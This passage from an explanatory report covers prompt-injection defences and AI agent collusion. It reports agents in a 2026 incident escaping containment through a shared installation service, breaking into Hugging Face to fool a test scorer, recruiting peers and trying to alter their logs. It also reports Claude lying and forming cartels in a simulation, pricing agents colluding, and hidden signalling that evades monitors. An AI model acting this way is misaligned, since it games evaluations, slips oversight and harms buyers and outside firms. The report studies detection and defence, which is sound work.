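| Tool policy (Progent) | 15.4% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
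| Detection and removal (DRIFT's isolator) | 6.6% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent uses a language model to write a policy for each task, and software enforces it. It had almost no effect on the attacks but prevented about a fifth of the legitimate work. On the two models examined in detail, it blocked only 8 of 116 calls that carried out an attack. The software enforced the policies correctly, but they rarely restricted the values that mattered, because the agent had to look those values up during the task.

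Detection and removal worked well against text that told the agent what to do, but less well against false statements of fact, which look like the ordinary contents of a dispute. The isolator completely removed about 80% of the attacks on the agent's objective but only about 30% of those on observations and state.

Much of CaMeL's improvement may come from agents that never reached the refund, because an agent that rarely finishes a task has few chances to finish it wrongly. If attacks had succeeded as often per completed task as they did without a defence, the attack success rate would have been about 2.4%, which is still higher than the measured 1.3%.

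*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for CaMeL's policies. It tests similar attacks in 144 cases. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, attacks succeeded 93% of the time without a defence and 0.7% of the time with CaMeL. The share of tasks completed also fell by about half, from 90% to 44%. By the same calculation, completing fewer tasks would by itself have reduced attack success only to about 45%, so CaMeL's checks blocked most of the attacks.

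Wang and colleagues propose a more selective check, AuthorityFlow. It uses the user's request to set which sources may determine each value, before it examines the agent's proposed call. It then traces where each value came from and blocks the call if any value came from a source that wasn't allowed to determine it. For example, the agent may use a hotel review to report what customers thought, but not to choose where to send the deposit. The attack success rate fell to 9%, and the agent still completed 83% of tasks when there was no attack.

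This looks like a better trade-off than CaMeL, but it relies on a language model to do the tracing and judge which sources have authority. With Llama 3.3 70B in that role, attack success rose to 24%. The researchers also didn't report attacks designed to fool the checker. Both benchmarks also give the agent access to a correct source. When the only evidence for a new bank account is the e-mail announcing it, tracing the value will show the manager where it came from, but not whether it is true.

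### Asking a person

When software can't decide, most designs ask a person. How much this protects the firm depends on whether that person notices harmful requests. The vendor's report that users approved 93% of permission prompts doesn't show whether they do. The same rate could come from users who approve without looking and stop only about 7% of harmful requests, or from users who look carefully and refuse every harmful request, if such requests are rare. A better test would mix staged attacks into ordinary work and count how many of the attacks users refuse.

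The first possibility is probably closer to the truth for agents that ask often. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Other people turn off the confirmation prompts. The attack on Cursor in the table of eleven worked only if the developer had turned them off for the ticketing tool or the whole agent.

What an approval prompt shows matters as much as how often it appears. If the model writes the description of a payment, a hijacked model can describe a theft as routine. The trusted software should write the description instead, and show the values and their sources. For example, rather than asking a manager to allow "use of the payment tool", the prompt should say that the account number appears only in this morning's e-mail, so that the manager knows what to check. A system such as CaMeL already records these values and sources.

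Approving a whole plan in advance would mean fewer interruptions, which Foerster and colleagues list as one advantage of writing a plan. But their plans for computer use averaged 213 lines of code, which few managers would read. Approval is most useful when the software handles routine cases and a person makes only a few decisions, each about something they can check independently.

### If the model is fully hijacked

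Suppose an attacker can dictate everything the agent's model writes. Protections that rely on the model's judgement, such as training and warnings in the prompt, no longer help. Limits on what the agent is authorised to do still hold, provided that every action is checked against the policy and the model can't change the policy. The hijacked invoice agent still can't pay more than £2,000 or pay anyone not on the supplier list. But it can pay a genuine supplier twice, because the policy allows each payment.

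An attacker who hijacks CaMeL's quarantined model can make it give false answers but can't add steps. If the attacker hijacks the planner instead, it can write any program, so control-flow integrity is lost and only the policy check remains. CaMeL makes a planner hijack unlikely by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. However, the planner still reads the user's request, which sometimes includes text pasted from elsewhere, and tool descriptions, where a malicious MCP server can plant instructions. A firm that relies on the planner therefore also has to vet its tools.

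A capable model may also attack the trusted computing base. The revised version of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. No outsider directed the agents, and OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards. The agents' direct connections were restricted, but a shared service for installing software could make internet requests for them. The service also allowed communication between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another.

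The paper attributes this to incomplete mediation and poor control of information flow, and argues that it doesn't show that containment is hopeless. That seems right, but it offers a firm little reassurance if even a leading AI company struggles to apply the principle. The paper acknowledges that containment is especially hard to build and validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

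Limits outside the model have one practical advantage over training. Removing a permission can't make a previously forbidden action possible, as long as the enforcement works and stays the same. Retraining offers no similar guarantee. Anthropic warned, for example, that Claude Opus 5.5 had become easier to fool in some ways.

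## How do agents come to collude?

Limits on each agent's actions don't rule out harm from several agents acting together. Suppose two printers' sales agents would each quote £1,500 for a job if they competed, but both have learned to quote £1,900. The invoice agent can pay either printer without breaking its £2,000 cap, and no check on a single payment will reveal the overcharge.

Agents can come to collude in at least three ways. The table shows what incentive, channel or shared disposition (a tendency the agents have in common) each one needs.

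| Route | Incentive | Channel | Shared disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors hold back | Higher profits for all of them, and a likely response to anyone who cheats | None beyond the prices or output that each can see | Patience, or a reluctance to start price wars |
| Part of a team serves itself | Rewards that the subgroup can gain at the team's expense | Usually messages that the others don't see | Willingness to put the subgroup before the team |
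| Copies of a model misbehave together | A goal that each has and can't reach by permitted means | Somewhere to exchange messages or see what the others are doing | The same habits from training |

Copies that misbehave in the same way without influencing one another have only converged.

### Why competitors gain by holding back

Economists often study competition with a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output sets the price. In a simple example, two firms make the same product at a cost of £40 a unit, and each unit sells for 100 − *Q*/2 pounds, where *Q* is the number of units they make in total.

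If its rival makes *r* units, a firm earns most by making 60 − *r*/2. So when each firm makes 40, neither can earn more by changing only its own output. This is the Cournot–Nash outcome, the usual benchmark for competition between a few firms. A single owner of both firms would maximise their total profit, *Q* × (60 − *Q*/2), by making *Q* = 60 units, or 30 from each firm.

| What the firms do | Output | Price | Profit |
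|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 40 each | £60 | £800 each |
| Both maximise their joint profit | 30 each | £70 | £900 each |
| One holds back and the other cheats | 30 and 45 | £62.50 | £675 and £1,012.50 |

Holding back earns each firm another £100, while buyers get fewer units and pay more for them. But if one firm makes 30 units, the other does best by making 45, so neither should hold back if they play only once. When the game repeats, the first firm can respond to cheating by permanently going back to 40 units. The cheater then gains £112.50 once and loses £100 in every later round, so cheating is profitable only for a firm that values a pound next round at less than about 53p today.

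The threat fails if both firms know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other for cheating in that round, so both will cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start. Experimenters therefore usually hide the number of rounds. Even then, the theory shows only that patient firms can sustain restraint, not that they will, because competing in every round is also stable.

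### Agents that set prices

Older pricing software learned by trial and error, and in simulations it sometimes learned to keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that this software was harder to use in practice because it often needed long training and competitors might exploit it. A language model can start setting prices without special training.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents price competing products for 300 rounds. The products were similar but not identical, so a cheaper one attracted more customers without taking them all. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or say that the rival was software.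 The agents could not message each other.

At a unit cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92. If all the firms charged the higher price, each firm's profit would rise by about half. In the last 50 rounds, the agents consistently charged more than the competitive price.

How much more the agents charged depended on a few lines of the prompt. One version repeated that the agent should maximise profit. The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. The first produced substantially higher prices and brought total profit close to the maximum. Agents given the first version also said, when asked, that lower prices usually sell more, so the difference was not in what they knew. A firm could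 end up overcharging its customers because of a harmless-looking sentence, and someone inspecting the prompt would find no instruction to collude.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for pairs of agents that use different pricing algorithms. They mention that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. This makes the experiment relevant to real markets, though it is not evidence that those tools collude.

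To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers examined the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were worded more like avoiding one than starting one. The researchers then restarted the simulations at various early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence such as a warning not to provoke a price war, which led the agent to set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that worries about a price war can raise prices, but weaker evidence of how much they did so in the original runs, where fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned a price war by name.

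### Agents that divide a market

Firms can also avoid competing by selling different products. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) uses a Cournot game with two firms and two products. In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the price of each product followed the formula in the example above. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. They saw recent sales, prices and profits but not their rival's costs, and they could not communicate.

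Competing firms would each make some of both products, because even the firm with higher costs can sell at a profit. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each agent instead ended up as the only seller of one product. Lin and colleagues measured the harm by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. The surplus fell to about 73% of the competitive level, close to the level of about 67% that the same formula gives for perfect collusion.

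Six models took part, always playing against copies of themselves. Many divided the market, but only a few also cut output enough to harm consumers. Efficiency partly explains why firms specialise when each has a product it makes more cheaply. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50 and specialising saved almost nothing.

Once an agent had left a market, it never came back. In the main version, each firm would earn 1,800 a round if both made the monopoly output of their own product. A firm that returned to its rival's market would earn another 200 in the first round, but if that led both firms to compete again, each would earn only about 1,444 a round from then on. Staying out is therefore sensible for a patient firm that expects retaliation. Lin and colleagues take the agents' behaviour as a sign that the agents understood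 this. But an agent that kept copying an old plan into its notes would also have stayed out, even if it never considered retaliation.

### Collusion or best response?

These agents may have been colluding even if they were only responding as well as they could to the market they faced. In the Cournot example, making 30 units is each firm's best response if the other will punish it for making more, and this is how tacit collusion works. Fish and colleagues avoid the question of intent by defining algorithmic collusion as above-competitive prices that learning algorithms produce without human design. This definition makes collusion easier to measure, but it would also cover an agent that charged too much by mistake.

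More seriously, the high prices may not have depended on the rival at all. The agents may have picked up a general reluctance to cut prices from the business writing in their training data. Some agents in the pricing experiment charged even more than a monopolist would, which lowers both firms' profits and looks more like habit than a successful strategy.

There is also evidence that each agent's price depended on its rival's. On average, an agent lowered its price after its rival did and kept it lower for several rounds, and this response was stronger in the runs with higher prices. Fish and colleagues interpret this as reward and punishment. However, a firm competing normally will also lower its price after losing customers to a cheaper rival. A sharper test is to force one agent to cut its price once and see whether the other cuts its price further than its own immediate profit would justify.

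The most likely explanation seems to be some tacit collusion combined with a separate tendency not to cut prices. Customers pay too much either way, although competition law may treat the two differently.

Agents that can talk to their competitors may form cartels openly. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Training for another purpose can therefore make an agent more willing to collude.

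### A subgroup inside a team

Collusion within a team is harder to recognise, because the agents are supposed to cooperate. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures it by how much the team loses. In one of its simulations, agents acting for software engineers share out programming tasks. Each agent knows its own skills and free time. The agents discuss the tasks for several rounds, and then each claims one or none. The team's score rises when it completes important tasks and falls when costs are high or two agents claim the same task.

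Suppose the best allocation would score 100, but two agents steer the team towards one that scores 85. The team's loss, which the researchers call regret, is 15. Poor planning could cause the same loss, so they also calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. If each of the two agents could have earned 1 more point and each of the others 6 more, the pair has an advantage of 5. A language model also reads the messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

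The main experiment tested 19 models. The researchers picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel, without changing their instructions or hinting that they should collude. In a separate condition, they also told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. The table compares both conditions with teams that had only a public channel.

| Condition | Models whose pair gained any advantage | Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher |
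|---|---|---|
| Private channel, ordinary instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel, told to favour the pair | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude from the first row that most models have a propensity to collude. This seems too strong, because about half of the models would show some gain by chance even if the channel had no effect, and 11 of 19 is hardly more than half. The paper's own statistical tests support a weaker conclusion. Across all the models, the private channel raised the score for collusive messages by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The average advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real gain.

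The rise in the message scores is also hard to interpret. In one private message that the paper reproduces, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work, as a good teammate would. The pair could also talk more than the other agents, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did gain a statistically significant advantage in a follow-up with 50 repetitions, but the researchers had chosen it for the follow-up because its gain was already high in the main experiment.

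The researchers also describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but often choose actions that don't carry out the plan. Pairs of Kimi K2 agents, for example, gained little and passed over better options even when they were told to favour each other and could choose first. Encouraging deception didn't solve this. A simple instruction to maximise the pair's reward gave Kimi K2 a larger advantage than instructions to manipulate the rest of the team.

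Collusion is also much more dangerous when it involves an agent that the others depend on. In a simulated group of hospitals, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments, which had fewer actions open to them. When the researchers told coalitions with the supply agent to sabotage the whole system, the normalised loss rose from less than 0.10 in ordinary operation to between 0.16 and 0.30.

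### Messages that look innocent

Agents can sometimes collude without a private channel. *Position* (2025), a paper on responsible multi-agent systems, notes that research has shown hidden signalling between models is possible.

Agents can also coordinate in the open through statements that are each true, which is the subject of *Lying with Truths* (2026). Suppose the firm's manager asks two agents whether to keep using the same printer, and both have a reason to favour it. One reports that the printer has delivered on time for three months, and the other that its prices are lower than last year. Both reports are true, but neither mentions that a fifth of the last batch of leaflets was unreadable, so the manager gets a false impression of the printer.

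Checking each statement would not reveal the problem, because the agents coordinate by leaving out the same information. Even this shared omission doesn't prove collusion, since both agents may have worked from the same incomplete records.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unsanctioned coordination between agents is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour.

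METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

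The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received, by mistake, a task they could not complete honestly. They had found a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got them, so they wanted a general way to make it pass them. METR therefore concludes that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal an answer key.

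The agents divided up the work. One issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others also passed work on. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing but which would produce information for what they called the "collective". Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had little left to lose and pressed them to volunteer. According to METR, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the board's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

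These findings are approximate. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR states that any other removal important to the conclusions is noted in the report.

### Did the agents collude?

By the definition used here, the agents colluded. Their coordination served the group's aim of passing the tests and went against the interests of OpenAI, which wanted a valid measurement, and of Hugging Face, which had no part in the tests. Some agents sacrificed their own results, but collusion can benefit a group without benefiting every member. The agents failed to find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, but they still colluded, just as a cartel has colluded even if it fails to raise prices.

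It is less clear that this counts as collusion if collusion has to be secretive, as the word ordinarily implies. Many agents wanted to alter the records of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The looser definition that Hammond and colleagues use for machines doesn't require secrecy. Anderson likewise describes the agents as colluding in a setting where they should have been independent.

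Accidental convergence explains how the incident began but not how it continued. Agents with similar training were stuck on impossible tasks, and many separately began to look for ways to cheat. Once they had the board, they took assignments from one another and used one another's results, so they were no longer acting independently. It is less clear how much the board worsened their behavior. As Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already trying to cheat, so it may mostly have brought together agents that were misbehaving anyway.

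The agents included two different models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI model, so the disposition they shared may come from similar training. Anderson reports that OpenAI partly blames the problem on training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which may have made them too ready to take orders from other agents. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

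Anthropic's models have coordinated in this way as well as OpenAI's. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. He considers that case less serious, but he expects misbehaviour to be highly correlated between copies of a model. Something in their shared environment could trigger misbehaviour in many of them at once, even if they never communicate. He therefore recommends that any model monitoring the agents be a different one, ideally from another family, because a copy might misbehave at the same time as they do.

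## Can collusion be detected and prevented?

A monitor can look for collusion in agents' actions, their messages or the internal workings of their models. The manager who receives two quotes of £1,900 can see only the quotes. A marketplace that carries the sellers' messages can read those too, and a company that runs every agent itself can also examine the models. None of the methods described here has yet shown an error rate low enough to justify punishing anyone on its evidence alone.

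### Patterns in behaviour

Two agents' actions are statistically independent if knowing what one did doesn't help predict what the other did. Suppose two sellers each bid high in half of a long series of tenders and low in the rest. If they bid independently, exactly one will bid high in about 50% of tenders. If this happens in 80% of tenders, they may be taking turns to win. Mutual information measures how strongly the bids are linked. It is 0 if they are independent, 1 bit if each bid completely reveals the other, and about 0.28 bits in the 80% case.

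A permutation test checks whether chance could easily have produced the pattern. The monitor shuffles one seller's bids among the tenders many times and counts how often the shuffled bids look as closely linked as the real ones.

Neither measure shows why the bids are linked. If the price of paper rises, both sellers will probably raise their bids, so a monitor that ignores paper prices will give a false alarm. Comparing only tenders with similar paper prices avoids this, but the same fix can't be applied to unknown causes. A company that runs both agents can instead force one of them to change its bid in a simulation, which is the test suggested earlier for pricing agents.

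Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a method for agents that belong to different organisations, where nobody can inspect anyone else's models. It combines five signals:

- mutual information between the agents' outputs and results such as who won a tender;
- a permutation test that shuffles the agents' identities;
- unusual patterns in their wording;
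- the timing of their messages and actions;
- patterns in their tool calls.

Software turns these into one score and compares it with scores from control runs in which no agents collude. For a false alarm rate of 1%, it sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of control runs exceed. Ghanem also aims for 0.1%, which would require about 1,000 control runs. The real false alarm rate will match the target only if ordinary traffic resembles the controls. For example, a jump in paper prices could set off many alarms at once if the controls didn't include one.

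Ghanem plans to test the method on groups of 4 to 16 agents in three simulated settings: a tendering market, a panel of reviewers and a shared software project. The monitor would see all, half or a quarter of the agents' activity. But the paper, submitted in August 2026, contains no measured error rates. Its results tables hold placeholder figures, which Ghanem says must be replaced before publication.

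The paper does derive a limit on any monitor of this kind. Let α be the false alarm rate and ε the relative entropy between ordinary and collusive activity, a measure of how much their statistics differ. The share of collusion that the monitor detects can't exceed α + √(ε/2). If α is 1% and ε is 0.005, the monitor will catch at most 6% of collusion. Watching for longer can raise the limit. If each round independently adds 0.005 to ε, the limit after 100 rounds is 51%. This result follows from standard statistics and doesn't depend on the missing experiments, but nobody knows what value of ε to expect from real agents.

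### Reading the messages

A monitor that can read messages may catch agents that discuss their plans openly, as those behind the Hugging Face attack did on their message board. Language models can read such messages at scale. Ordinary teamwork is likely to cause false alarms, because two agents that privately divide up some tasks may be cheating their colleagues or just avoiding duplicated work.

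Colluding agents' messages can also look innocent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) simulated blackjack games in which two of four players had secretly agreed to pass information through their table talk. Strong Claude models could not tell these games from honest ones by reading the transcripts, unless they had seen examples of that kind of signal. When given examples of collusion from a different setting, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 collusive games.

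Agents may sometimes collude without saying so in writing. In another experiment, two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough information to do it properly. At least one agent behaved collusively in 229 of 480 rounds by approving work it could not verify. A language model found the coordination stated in the agents' written explanations in only two of those rounds.

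### Looking inside the models

As a language model processes text, it produces numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to use these activations to predict, for example, whether an agent is deceiving others. Researchers had mostly used probes on one agent at a time. Rose and colleagues applied them to groups of agents and built a benchmark called NARCBench, first published in April 2026 and later revised.

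Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions in which four agents discussed a choice, such as which of two patients should receive a liver, and then voted. In half of the 100 runs, two of the agents had secret instructions to push for a particular option and could plan in private. Of these 50 runs, they kept the 36 in which both agents voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

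The probe scores each agent, and the monitor has to combine these scores into a verdict on the group. It might take the highest score, or compare the average of the top two with the average of the other two. Rose and colleagues tried five methods, one of which skips the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are. They know of no test that is best for every size of colluding group and every strength of signal.

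The table shows how well the five methods ranked collusive runs above honest ones. A score of 1 means every collusive run ranked above every honest run, and 0.5 is chance. Each range covers all five methods. The new tasks included code review, stock recommendations and news writing. The probes were not trained on these tasks or on blackjack.

| Model | Committees | New tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
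| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

At least one method worked almost perfectly on blackjack for every model, far better than the transcript readers did. But anyone running a monitor has to choose a method before knowing the answer, and a method that works in one setting can fail in another. Comparing activations directly scored 0.99 on blackjack with GPT-OSS but 0.48 on the new tasks with Qwen. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents instead of four, the range of scores for Qwen on the new tasks fell to 0.45–0.64.

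Ranking runs is easier than deciding when to raise an alarm. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs on the new tasks. Even the 1% is uncertain, because 36 honest runs are too few to measure such a low rate. If none of them had raised a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 8%, at the 95% confidence level.

The probes generalised poorly to uninstructed collusion. Three of the five methods did no better than chance on the agents that approved each other's unverifiable work, and the best scored 0.73. These results may understate the probes' accuracy, because Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement without colluding, in which case a low probe score for them would be correct.

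The training method could also cause false alarms. Only the colluders had secret instructions to mislead the group, so the probe may partly detect secrecy in general. It might then flag an honest purchasing agent that must keep its firm's budget confidential. To reduce the probe's reliance on such cues, Rose and colleagues varied the scenarios and gave all four agents the same final request, but they accept that some reliance may remain.

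Probes need the activations of every agent they monitor. A company has these for models it runs itself, and an AI provider has them for the models it serves. Two rival printing companies are unlikely to give each other that access.

### How many alarms are real?

A detector with good-sounding error rates can still be wrong most of the time if collusion is rare. Suppose that 1% of interactions are collusive, and that a monitor detects 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 interactions:

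| | Interactions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, so if each alarm led to an automatic fine, about 85% of the fines would be mistakes. An alarm from this monitor is a good reason to examine the records or delay a contract, but it is not enough to punish anyone.

Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% while keeping detection at 90% would greatly increase the share of alarms that are real, to about 48%. With the 38% detection rate that the probes achieved on new tasks, the share would be 28%. Another option is to check each alarm with a second test. If that test has the original error rates and makes its mistakes independently, 77% of the interactions that both tests flag will be collusive. The second test would add much less if both tests ignored paper prices, because they would make the same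 mistakes.

Monitors can also build up evidence over time. In a method that Rose and colleagues describe but leave for future testing, the monitor starts with a score of 1. After each round, it multiplies the score by how much more likely that round's data are with collusion than without. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. If the agents are honest, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. Seven rounds of data that are each twice as likely with collusion would trigger the alarm, since 2⁷ is 128. But the 1% limit depends on an accurate description of honest behaviour. If that description omits the effect of paper prices on both sellers, evidence against them can build up every time paper prices change.

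### Reducing opportunity and motive

Because detection is so uncertain, it makes sense to give agents less opportunity and less incentive to collude. One measure is to remove channels they don't need for their work, such as the route through the software-installation service in the Hugging Face incident. But this would not stop two sellers from reacting to each other's published prices.

Another defense is to separate duties, so that no agent can both choose a supplier and approve the payment. This matters most for agents that others depend on, such as the one in charge of supplies in the hospital simulation.

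Separating duties achieves little if the two agents make the same mistakes or have the same incentive. Using different models for the worker and the reviewer makes shared mistakes less likely, which is why Anderson recommends it for monitors. It doesn't remove a shared incentive, and Fish and colleagues found that agents set high prices even when their pricing algorithms differed. The firm could stop rewarding its payment checker for every invoice cleared, but rewarding it for every invoice rejected would encourage it to reject genuine ones. Rewarding correct decisions would be better, though someone would have to audit a sample of invoices to identify them.

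### Prohibitions and penalties

The simplest way to discourage collusion is to tell agents not to do it. *Institutional AI* compared this with enforced penalties in a market based on the two-product Cournot experiment by Lin and colleagues. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in matching pairs and in mixed ones. They ran each of three conditions 90 times:

- **No rules:** the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
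- **Prohibition:** each agent's prompt also contained a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market.
- **Enforced rules:** software watched the public market data and applied a published series of penalties, from a warning to a fine and then suspension.

Under the enforced rules, agents received a notice each round with their status and ways to improve it. Penalties could expire, and agents could also earn their way back to good standing. The software didn't change the quantities they chose.

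The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The average fell from 3.1 with no rules to 1.8 with enforcement, and the share of severe cases fell from 50% to 5.6%. The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

These grades measure how far the firms divided the market. With unit costs of 40 and 50, competing firms would devote about 64% of their output to the cheaper product. Under the paper's formulas, a run counts as at least moderate once a firm exceeds about 67%, and as severe above about 84%. Complete specialisation would therefore count as severe even if both firms produced enough to keep prices low. The fall in the grades shows that agents divided the market less sharply, but it does not by itself show that buyers paid less.

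It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties, because the agents under enforcement received regular notices too, and the comparison has no condition with notices but no penalties. Prompts can still matter, even though one written ban failed. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested charged less when their prompt encouraged aggressive pricing, so advice on how to compete may work better than a rule against colluding.

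*Institutional AI* gives a simple condition for penalties to deter a firm that cares only about profit:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the earlier Cournot example, Δπ is £100 a round. If a colluding firm has a 25% chance of a penalty each round, the penalty must cost it at least £400 to offset that profit.

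The condition leaves out false alarms, which weaken deterrence because a firm that competes can still be penalised. If a competing firm has a 5% chance of a penalty each round, competing reduces the risk by only 20 percentage points, and the penalty must rise to £500. The competing firm would then lose an average of £25 a round and, if the errors were independent, have a 92% chance of at least one wrongful penalty in 50 rounds. Starting with a warning, as the experiment did, greatly reduces the cost of such mistakes.

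### When no one controls all the agents

The experimenters could impose rules on both firms because they ran the whole market. In practice, each agent may belong to a different organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* considers who could act in such cases. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026.

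They distinguish three situations by how much governance the agents share. The table gives examples of controls from the government's summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026).

| Who governs the agents | Controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Structured handoffs, a mix of models, a coordinating agent, saved states to return to | That organisation |
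| Several organisations under agreed rules | Structured handoffs, monitoring of messages, reasoning and actions, honeypot evaluations, circuit breakers | Each organisation for its own agents; the shared body for patterns across all of them |
| No common authority | Proof of personhood, identities that show whom an agent works for, detection of groups of fake identities | Whoever runs the shared infrastructure |

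A structured handoff is a message with fixed fields, such as item, price and date, which leave agents less room to make a private agreement. A honeypot evaluation tests whether agents behave differently when told that nobody is monitoring them. A circuit breaker halts activity when suspicious patterns such as synchronised price changes appear.

The department lists the second group of controls specifically to counter collusion and similar failures. The first group is mainly meant to stop errors from spreading between agents, and the third to stop one agent from posing as many. An organisation without shared rules can still limit what its own agent may do, or let it deal only with agents that meet a voluntary standard, but the department notes that the identity registers and reputation systems this would need are not yet widely established.

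The most useful control for the two printers would be to monitor prices across all sellers, which neither can do fully alone. They also have little reason to want this, since both profit from the higher price. Reid and colleagues exclude cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules, so their framework doesn't cover a printer that hides data from the monitor. A marketplace operator or a group of buyers would have more reason to enforce the rules, unless it also earns more when prices are high.

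### The cost to useful cooperation

All these measures also restrict legitimate cooperation between agents. If a structured handoff only has fields for an item, a price and a date, a printer's agent can't warn that the paper has changed and the colours may look different. Adding a comment field would solve this but reopen the channel the handoff was meant to close. Using different models for the worker and reviewer costs more to test and maintain, and the models may misunderstand each other more often. A circuit breaker that responds to synchronised price rises may halt a market where no one is colluding on a day when paper prices jump.

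Monitoring can even make collusion easier if it gives every participant a full record of its rivals' bids, because a seller could then notice and respond to a price cut sooner. The data should therefore go to a neutral operator, which could return an overall result without revealing individual bids.

How much cooperation to give up to prevent collusion depends on what the agents are for. Competing sellers rarely need to talk to each other before they bid, so a marketplace can block private messages between them without losing much useful cooperation. Agents that write software together need to discuss unexpected problems, so a firm may reasonably let them talk freely but require a separate reviewer to give final approval.

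## How does the threat model change as an agent's action space grows?

An agent's action space consists of its tools, the arguments they accept, the resources they reach and the sequences of calls they allow. A threat model that fits an agent may become wrong when the action space grows, even if the agent's existing parts work as before. This happened to Hardy's compiler, whose code became unsafe when engineers gave it one more permission.

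### Seven kinds of growth

In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) order threats by an agent's level of autonomy. A false belief leads to a wrong answer if the agent can only reason, a wrong action if it has tools, and a mistake that spreads through a group if it works with other agents. But agents don't have to gain capabilities in that order. A firm might add a browser to an agent with no memory, or memory to one that works alone. The table therefore treats each kind of growth separately.

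| What grows | Assumption that fails | What to add to the threat model |
|---|---|---|
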